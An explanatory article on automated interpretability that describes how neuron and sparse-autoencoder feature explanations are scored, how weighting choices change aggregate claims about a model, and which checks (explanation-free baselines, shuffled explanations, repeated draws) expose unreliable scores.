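# From explanation scores for single components to claims about a whole AI model

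## Components, explanations and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain the internal parts of another. Even a modest language model has hundreds of thousands of these parts, too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have a second model write a sentence about each one, for example that it responds to legal terms. They then test how well the sentence predicts when the part is active, which gives a number called the explanation score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Later pipelines have extended it to millions of parts in larger models.

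### Neurons, the residual stream and next-token loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

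Inside each layer, an attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward part, with one activation value per token. GPT-2 XL, whose neurons Bills and colleagues explained, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave a probability of 0.01. After training, researchers can alter a model's activations and use the rise in next-token loss to measure the damage.

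Many neurons respond to more than one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One hypothesis about the cause, adopted in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), is superposition, in which the model learns more concepts than the layer has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can give each concept one of these directions, and the overlap does little harm so long as few concepts are present at any one token. As a result, concepts no longer correspond to individual neurons.

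### What a dictionary does

A dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, with the encoding step on the left and the decoding step on the right:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

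Here x is the vector of activations at one token. The vector z has one entry per feature, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its entry in z. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared error keeps x̂ close to x, and the λ term keeps most entries of z at zero. Gao and colleagues drop the λ term and instead keep only the k largest entries of z.

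A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features. According to *DECODE* (2026), typical dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The reconstruction is never exact, so some of what the layer computes is not captured by any feature and will not be explained. Training finds a direction for each feature but does not name it, and researchers have to check afterwards whether the direction stands for one concept. Neurons and features are both components, meaning single parts of a model that each need their own explanation.

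### From activating text to a score

The procedure involves a subject model whose components need explaining, an explainer that writes the explanations, and a judge that uses them to predict the components' activity. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to features from the residual stream of a small open model. One of those features, number 1-0002, serves as an example here.

They ran the subject model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the feature's activation at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then selected the 20 fragments with the strongest activation. Any feature that varied in fewer than 20 fragments was dropped at this point and received no explanation or score. GPT-4, the explainer, received five of the 20 fragments with their activations and produced the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

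The judge, GPT-3.5, received this explanation and ten more fragments without their activations, five from the strongly activating set and five random. It predicted a value for each of the 640 tokens. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, which was 0.55. Its neighbours in the dictionary scored 0.57 (the number 5, with some names and nouns), 0.33 (parts of names, especially last names), 0.19 (legal terms) and −0.11 (actions by a subject or object).

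Mixing top and random fragments is a compromise. Most features fire so rarely that 640 random tokens would probably contain no strong activations to predict. Drawing half the fragments from the top ensures that the test set contains some, but it also makes the test set quite unlike ordinary text.

In the original work at OpenAI, GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and judged them. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, though the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In a more demanding test, the team replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how far the subject model's output shifted. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), this test was expensive, so the team mostly relied on the correlation between real and predicted activations as a reasonable proxy.

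### Four scores

The number in the example is a **simulation score**. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the exact form, a Pearson correlation over all tokens of all test texts pooled together:

r = cov(a, p) / (sd(a) · sd(p))

where a stands for the real activations and p for the predicted ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0. Doubling every prediction, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the score unchanged, so the judge has to get the pattern right and not the scale.

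Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to produce a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) counted about 46,700 output tokens to score one feature on 100 texts this way. They proposed treating an explanation as a classifier instead and asking the judge only for a yes or no.

For a **detection score**, the judge sees the explanation and a batch of whole texts and marks those on which the component should be active. In an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI, the research group behind it, used 50 activating texts, spread over the whole range from weak to strong activation, and 20 random texts without activation. A judge that always answered yes would be right on 71 percent of these, so the usual measure is balanced accuracy:

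BA = ½ × (share of activating texts marked yes + share of other texts marked no)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and always answering yes yields 0.5, the chance level. Some pipelines instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one. AUC has the same range and chance level.

A **fuzzing score** uses the same formula, but each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. This tests whether the explanation picks out the right words, rather than the right texts as in detection. In EleutherAI's version, the wrong items were activating texts with randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. Chance is again 0.5.

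The **purity score**, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turns the test around. A judge rates natural texts for how clearly they express the concept in the explanation: 0 for absent, 1 for partly present, 2 for clearly present. The 1s go out as ambiguous. The texts that remain are then ranked by the component's activation, and the score is the average precision of that ranking:

AP = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) × P_j

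At each activation threshold j, P_j is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and R_j is the share of all concept texts that are above it. Purity is 1 if every concept text has a higher activation than every other text. A random ranking would score roughly the share of concept texts in the sample, so a purity of 0.6 is well above chance if one text in ten expresses the concept, but only slightly above chance if half of them do.

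The yes-or-no scores made scoring explanations much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues report that detection needs about 240 output tokens per feature. With the open model Llama 70b as judge, scoring 100,000 features this way costs $588, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. They put the cost of writing a million explanations at about $200. EleutherAI put the whole job for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with some $200,000 using earlier methods. The cheaper scores also agreed with people about as well as simulation did. On 81 explanations, the rank correlation with human grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

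### Too broad and too narrow

Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "every instance of 'stop'" is wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on "bus stop". Yet Gao and colleagues later wrote that this explanation gets a high simulation score.

EleutherAI uses the same example, with "won't" in place of "can't", to distinguish two kinds of error. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers all the text on which the component fires, but low precision because it also covers much text on which the component does not fire. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision because the component fires on all the text it covers, but low recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

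An invented example shows how the two errors affect each score. It uses five activating fragments, three with "don't stop" and two with "can't stop", and five random fragments without "stop". Every fragment is 64 tokens long. The component has activation 10 on "stop" in the activating fragments and 0 everywhere else, and the judge applies each explanation perfectly. For fuzzing, each activating fragment appears once with "stop" marked and once with another token marked. The last column adds five fragments in which "stop" occurs in another phrase and the component has activation 0.

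| Score | Too narrow: "stop" after "don't" | Too broad: any "stop" | Too broad, with five "bus stop" fragments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (chance 0) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Detection (chance 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing (chance 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Purity (chance varies) | 0.60 (chance 0.30) | 1.00 (chance 0.50) | 0.83 (chance 0.67) |

All four scores fall for the narrow explanation. For the broad one, three of them fall only when the test includes the right counterexamples. The fuzzing score does not fall even then, because its wrong items are random tokens in activating texts, and a random token is rarely "stop".

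Random texts rarely contain those counterexamples. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely one is to appear for a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If q is the share of all texts that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts in the original scoring set exposes the error is 1 − (1 − q)⁵. When one text in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers can get a perfect score.

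Puri and colleagues report a real case much like "stop". A feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" had the explanation "belt", yet its purity was high. A further test, which they call clarity, exposed the error. In this test, a model writes new texts from the explanation alone, and the researchers check whether the feature fires on them. Sentences about belts mostly left it inactive. This test can also miss errors, since a model asked for sentences with "stop" might happen to write only "don't stop". Still, its texts are written to fit the explanation, and the counterexamples to an overly broad explanation are among such texts.

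A high score on the usual tests is therefore better evidence that an explanation covers the component's strong activations than that it covers nothing else. The score also depends on the test set. Chen found that on some stored items, a rule that never reads the explanation outscores the judge. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran all four scores side by side in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and saw the same feature's score change with the sample of text.

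All four scores concern the texts on which a component is active. None of them measures what effect that activity has, and better test texts would not remove this limit. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

The result is a very long table with a row for every component, each containing a one-sentence explanation and its score. Some researchers hope to use such explanations to support claims about the whole model. Cunningham and colleagues write of "enumerative safety", the hope that a complete list of a model's features, in terms people can understand, would guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. To argue anything of the kind, a developer would have to show what the explanations and scores for individual components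 imply about the model as a whole.

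## Stating what is claimed and choosing the weights

That work starts with writing down the claim, before anyone computes a number. A dispute in October 2026 shows why. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern models make sense on their own and that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. He cited preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audits treat each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

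Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, disagreed. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage of the exchange, lists two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Nanda's team had already explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Cammarata acknowledged that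 some readers had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since added experiments from Goodfire on how well descriptions of neurons predict their activity.

### What the two percentages count

Cammarata counted poles, giving each one equal weight regardless of how much it affects the model's output. A pole passes if an auditor can state its one main job. The count leaves out how neurons work together, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of these combinations is still an open question.

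Hilton's figure is a share of "inner workings", and the news summary gives no unit or method for it. A figure of that size is easy to reach if the total includes interactions. Suppose researchers understand 18,000 of the 20,000 neurons in a layer, or 90%, but none of the interactions between pairs of neurons. There are about 200 million pairs, so if neurons and pairs are counted together, researchers understand 18,000 of about 200 million items, or 0.009%. Hilton may have meant something quite different, but the example shows that a person could accept both percentages without contradiction.

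Hilton's colleagues want more than labels. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using a model's learned algorithm to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if no one has ever seen it do so. One-sentence descriptions of every neuron would still fall far short of such an estimate.

Percentages like these are easily repeated without saying what they are percentages of. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "maybe" we understand 3% of how neural networks work, without specifying in the quotation what the 3% is a share of. Press coverage of Cammarata's essay had the same problem. The Chinese title of an article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the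 figure of 99 to 100% refers to the last layer of one image-recognition model.

Agreeing to count poles would not settle the number either, because people can disagree about what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the era, so its job looks wider when auditors include weak activations. Some of the neuron's seemingly unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", a connection the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. During training, another neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who has followed this neuron through training will probably count one job with offshoots, while someone who has only the activating texts might count two or three.

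An auditor can set the cutoff for weak activations at a fixed percentile of each neuron's activations or at a fixed fraction of its strongest activation. For a neuron with a few very strong activations and many weak ones, the percentile cutoff keeps far more of the weak ones. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. He gives the percentages partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without them. He warns against optimizing a single "cleanliness" score or holding to it too tightly, and regards it as "a broad pointer to the regime a neural network is in".

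### The general form of a summary

Most of the single numbers that people quote for a model are weighted means:

S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is the score of component i and w_i is its weight. As long as no weight is negative, S is the expected score of a component drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. Computing S requires four choices, and Cammarata's audit fits this form as follows.

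| Choice | In the audit of Qwen3-32B | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Neuron poles | Neurons of one layer, features of a dictionary |
| Inputs | The texts on which auditors examined each pole | Computer code, medical questions, attempts to misuse the model |
| Score s | 1 for one main job, 0 otherwise | Simulation, detection, fuzzing or purity score |
| Weight w | 1 for every pole | Share of variance, effect on the model's loss |

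For the same neurons, changing only how the poles are scored already changes the audit figures. S is about 0.90 if a pole with two related jobs counts as a failure, about 0.94 if it gets half credit, and about 0.97 if it gets full credit.

Choosing which components to count is harder, because different parts of a model may store information in different ways. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If this is right, audits of neurons and of directions in the residual stream could give very different results for the same model without either being wrong.

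The researcher also has to either include components that have no score or state that they are left out. Many pipelines skip components that are active too rarely to test. If a layer has 1,000 components with a mean score of 0.75 and another 1,000 without scores, the mean is 0.75 when the researcher ignores the unscored components and 0.38 when the researcher counts them as zero. Zero is probably too low, since nobody has tried to explain those components, but a claim about the whole layer can't ignore them.

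*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites one of researchers' original reasons for taking up interpretability, which was that models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations nobody expected. Scores measured on inputs from ordinary web text may be a poor guide to what the components do in those situations.

The same formula covers summaries that do not look like averages of explanation scores, such as variance explained. Let i run over the dimensions of a layer's activations, let w_i be the variance of dimension i, and let s_i be the fraction of that variance that the dictionary's reconstruction reproduces. The weighted mean is then the share of the layer's total variance that the reconstruction reproduces. This calculation uses no written explanations, so a dictionary can have a high value even if nobody can say what any of its features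 represent.

### One set of scores, three answers

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A layer has 1,000 components in three groups. Group A has 900 ordinary components with good explanations. Group B has 99 components that have poor explanations and play a large part in the model's predictions. Group C is a single component that varies enormously from token to token, has an excellent explanation and has little effect on the output.

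| Group | Components | Score | Share of variance | Share of effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.80 | 8% | 20% |
| B | 99 | 0.30 | 2% | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 5% |

With equal weights, the mean is

(900 × 0.80 + 99 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.75

With each group's share of variance as its weight, it is

0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.93

and with its share of the effect on loss, it is

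0.20 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.43

All three calculations are correct. A developer could quote 0.75 to support a claim that people can describe a typical component. The 0.93 depends almost entirely on one component, and improving all 99 explanations in group B from 0.30 to a perfect 1.00 would raise it by only 0.014. The same improvement would raise the effect-weighted mean from 0.43 to 0.96. For a claim about what drives the model's predictions, 0.43 is therefore the most relevant of the three, though its weights are the least reliable.

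The real effects of components need not add up to 100%. Researchers usually measure a component's effect as the rise in loss when they switch it off. Suppose two components do the same work and either one is enough. Switching off one doesn't raise the loss, but switching off both raises it by 1. Each component would get a weight of 0, although the model depends on the pair. If the model instead needs both components at once, switching off either or both raises the loss by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

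Some components make predictions worse, so the loss falls when researchers switch them off, and their weights are negative. Two components with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a weighted mean of 1.06, which is above the perfect score of 1. Anyone who reports an effect-weighted figure therefore has to say whether they switched components off one at a time or in groups, and how they treated negative effects.

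The weights also depend on the inputs. If group A had 60% of the effect on computer code and group B had 35%, with everything else as before, the effect-weighted mean on code would be 0.63, even though no explanation had improved.

Writing the claim down first matters because a developer who picks the weights after seeing the scores can report almost any number between the lowest and highest scores, here 0.30 and 0.95, without stating anything false. With weights of zero or more, S always lies in that range, and some set of weights produces each value in it.

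### Five kinds of claim

People use explanations and scores to support at least five kinds of claim about a model. A mean score bears directly on only some of them, and weighting it does not help when a mean is the wrong kind of evidence for the claim.

One good example is enough to show that a model has a component for some concept, regardless of the other components' scores. But the evidence needed depends on the claim's wording. To show that a neuron responds only to the Titanic, rather than just strongly to it, researchers also have to test texts about other ships. If "for" means that the model uses the neuron to talk about the Titanic, they have to change the neuron's activation and look at the output.

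Cammarata's 90% supports a broader claim, that most components are describable. Equal weights suit this claim because it is about components, not their importance. Stated in advance, the claim might be: "Of 200 neuron poles drawn at random from all layers of the model, at least 85% have one main job according to two independent judges, who look at activations above half of each pole's maximum on a fixed sample of web text." If 90% of the 200 poles pass, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the result would just support the claim. That margin covers only random sampling error, not disagreement about what counts as one job, which could easily be larger.

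The claim that the explanations suffice to reproduce the model's behavior is much stronger. Small errors in single components can add up. If a behavior depends on ten components in a row, and predictions from the explanations are right 90% of the time for each, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. The explained components may also leave out part of the layer. In the online discussion *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Leo Gao of OpenAI proposed judging dictionaries separately on how faithfully they reconstruct what the model does and on whether people can give necessary and sufficient explanations for when their features activate. A claim of sufficiency needs both, and the direct way to test it is to run the model on what the explanations predict. Hilton's phrase "inner workings" is closer to this kind of claim than to a count of describable neurons,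 which may be why the two researchers' numbers were so far apart.

Safety arguments often need to claim that nothing in the model does a certain thing. For such a claim, the leftover 2 to 4% matters more than the 90%. Even in GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, that would be about 6,000 to 12,000 neurons, and the mechanism in question might be among them. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

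Finally, a comparison between models is fair only if the components, inputs, score and weights are the same for both, and they rarely are when the numbers come from different projects. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 on their rubric. Comparing these results with the 90% for Qwen3-32B doesn't show that newer models are fifty times as interpretable, because the tools and the definition of success changed along with the models.

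Cammarata also offers a better-controlled comparison. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. This is good evidence that the architecture matters, at least for this layer and by his own judgment of what is easy. Part of the gap is probably due to better tools, because the tools have improved since the first study and he says that weak ones made the old layer look worse than it was.

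Even with a single method, the comparison between models can depend on whether the result is reported as a share or a count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models by keeping only the most active neurons at each token and setting the rest to zero. It measured the smallest share of neurons each model had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which makes the largest look more interpretable. But the largest model also has about 35 times as many neurons, so someone trying to follow its computation at a single token would have about twenty times as many neurons to read.

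## Checking that the scores measure the explanations

A component can get a high score for reasons that have little to do with its explanation, which makes a weighted mean of the scores less reliable. The layout of the test items may reveal the answer, or the result may depend on which texts the pipeline sampled. The explanation may also be right about a pattern that the model never had to learn, or that it doesn't use. Researchers can check for each of these problems on a few hundred components before averaging any scores. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least compute, which needs no language model, and to leave experiments on the subject model until last.

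### Rules that never read the explanation

An explanation-free baseline is the score that a rule gets on the same test items without using the explanation. Chen calculated these baselines for the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features, explanations and scores. The sample was 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored runs, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

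In these tests, the judge assesses marked tokens. Neuronpedia cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The pipeline marks the most active tokens in the activating texts, nearly always including the ninth. In the non-activating texts, it marks the same few positions every time, and these almost never include the ninth. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

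The non-activating texts also carry more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, so a rule that only counts marks reaches 0.969. Chen found other giveaways in other pipelines:

| Test items | What the rule looks at | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Whether the center token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
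| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL neurons (simulation) | Whether the text is among the first five in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Chen's own test set, GPT-2 small (simulation) | Best single position in the text | 0.015 | 0.331 |

The Gemma result comes from only 12 features. For the first row, Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code, because the stored runs don't record which tokens carried them, and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in non-activating texts are placed at random, the center rule drops to 0.880 and beats the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks are placed.

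These results don't prove that the judges took a shortcut. In the stored runs for 50 of the features, each of three judges saw 16 items on which the center rule gives the wrong answer, and each got 14 or 15 right. Sixteen items are too few to rule out a shortcut, and the judges may still have used the number of marks. But a judge's score of 0.838 is not evidence that the explanation was good, because a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores 0.979.

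There is a general limit on what such rules can score:

BA ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks in activating texts and in other texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the center token is marked in 90% of activating texts and 10% of the others. For a rule that uses only the center token's mark, TV is 0.8 and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.9. The remedy is to draw the marks for non-activating texts from the same distribution as the marks for activating texts. TV is then 0, and no rule that uses only the marks can beat a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. Chen derived this design but did not build a test set with it.

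Two other faults are easy to check for. One is testing explanations on texts the explainer has already seen. Chen found that EleutherAI's current code did this with ten of the 50 test texts for every feature. The other is leaving out the special token that marks the beginning of a text when recomputing a feature's activations. Chen's recomputed values had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

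### Shuffled explanations

The next check gives the same judge the same test items, but with an explanation of a different component. If the score hardly falls, the judge was not relying on the explanation.

For this test Chen built items without the position cue, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text for 49 features. Half of the windows had an activation at a random position, and half were drawn at random. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its mean simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both judges' scores clearly depended on the explanations. However, a rule that picks the best position separately for each feature, using the true activations, scores 0.171, and the difference between this and the Llama model's 0.194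 could be chance.

Simulation scores need one more step, because a judge can earn a pooled correlation in two ways. It can predict which texts activate the component more, or which tokens within a text do. Chen separates the two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the real and predicted text averages is r_b, and the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its tokens is r_w. Suppose a quarter of the variance lies between texts, so that η is 0.5, and a judge predicts every text's average perfectly but gives all tokens in a text the same value. Then r_b and η̂ are both 1, the first term is 0, and the score is 0.5, even though the predictions contain no information about how activations differ within a text.

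On 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, someone who knew only how active the neuron was in each text would score η, which averages 0.288. GPT-4's published simulations score 0.160. Jev scores 0.197 on the same neurons, but 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 comes from differences between texts. The result is better on the natural windows, where 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 comes from differences within texts and 0.045 from differences between them.

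Anyone who plans to aggregate scores needs to know whether a giveaway shifts all of them or also changes which components look best. Chen compared Jev's scores for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's centered snippets and on natural windows. The mean was 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on the windows, and 44 features scored lower on the windows, but the two sets also differ in length and composition. The order of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The snippet scores had a weaker rank correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity at the center. By Chen's preregistered criterion, the results did not show that the giveaway reorders features, though a test with one judge and 49 features could easily have missed a partial reordering. Still, the evidence so far counts more against quoting the level of a score than against comparing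 features on the same items.

### Repeating the measurement

A judge may read the explanation and still produce a score too noisy to use. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They repeated the scoring while changing one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples from a collection, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

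ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC near 1 means that the differences between features persist when scoring is repeated, and an ICC near 0 means that they are mostly noise. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
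|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. Estimates slightly below zero occur when a feature's own scores differ from one another about as much as they differ from other features' scores.

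The random draw is the most worrying row, because ideally it would not affect the scores. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, it accounts for 59% of the total variance. The type of dictionary accounts for less than 7%, even though such scores are often meant to compare dictionary types. These shares are approximate, since van der Ben and colleagues did not test every combination of conditions. The largest share for the type of dictionary in the study was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

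Averaging over several draws helps if some features consistently score higher than others. With a between-feature variance of 0.01 and a within-feature variance of 0.03, the ICC of a single draw is 0.25. If the draws are independent, averaging nine of them divides the within-feature variance by nine and raises the ICC to 0.75. By the same arithmetic, detection on Pythia-160M, with an ICC of 0.18, needs about five draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. For simulation, even the upper end of the ICC's confidence interval, 0.036, implies 27 draws to reach 0.5.

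Differences in scores between collections of texts are harder to judge. A feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, so such specialization is a less likely cause.

Much of this was not visible in the mean scores. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, though the mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. A mean can stay nearly constant while the scores of individual features rise and fall, because the changes cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues checked whether the same ten features scored highest in each run. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists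 from two random draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. In a pool of 250 features, two top-ten lists would share an average of 0.4 features by chance. A researcher who picks ten "well-explained" features for closer study after one draw has therefore mostly picked features that scored high by luck.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw as a minimum check, and using the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap of top lists is less than twice what chance would produce. Comparing the explanations from different runs cannot replace this check, because the explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. Detection was the steadiest of the four scores overall. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human grades in the work of Paulo and colleagues, was the only score with a poor ICC when just the wording changed.

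### Disagreement between explainers and between scores

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. *DECODE*, a tool for checking explanations by hand, uses agreement between several explainers as a first sign of reliability. For *DECODE*, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained the same 16,384 dictionary features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each explanation got a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score for its similarity to the activating texts, making nine scores per feature.

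The pattern of disagreement can show what went wrong. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the explanation captures the topic of the texts but misses the particular words that activate the feature. If the three explanations have little in common and the activating texts show no pattern, the problem is probably the feature rather than the explainer.

Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features with the tool, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. This put 45 to 51% of all features in the "well-explained" category and 43 to 46% in the category for features with no coherent pattern. The developers then used 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand to compare the experts with a rule that used only the scores. The rule labeled 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and recognized only 10% of them as incoherent, while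 the experts recognized 67 to 87%.

This comparison probably makes the scores look worse than they are. The rule's cutoff for "well explained" was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance on each of the three scores, so a stricter cutoff might have let fewer bad features through. One of the tool's developers settled the reference labels with help from a language model, and the 233 features included many difficult cases. The experts also did not fully agree with one another. But the comparison shows that a feature can pass a score threshold and still look like noise to people who read its texts.

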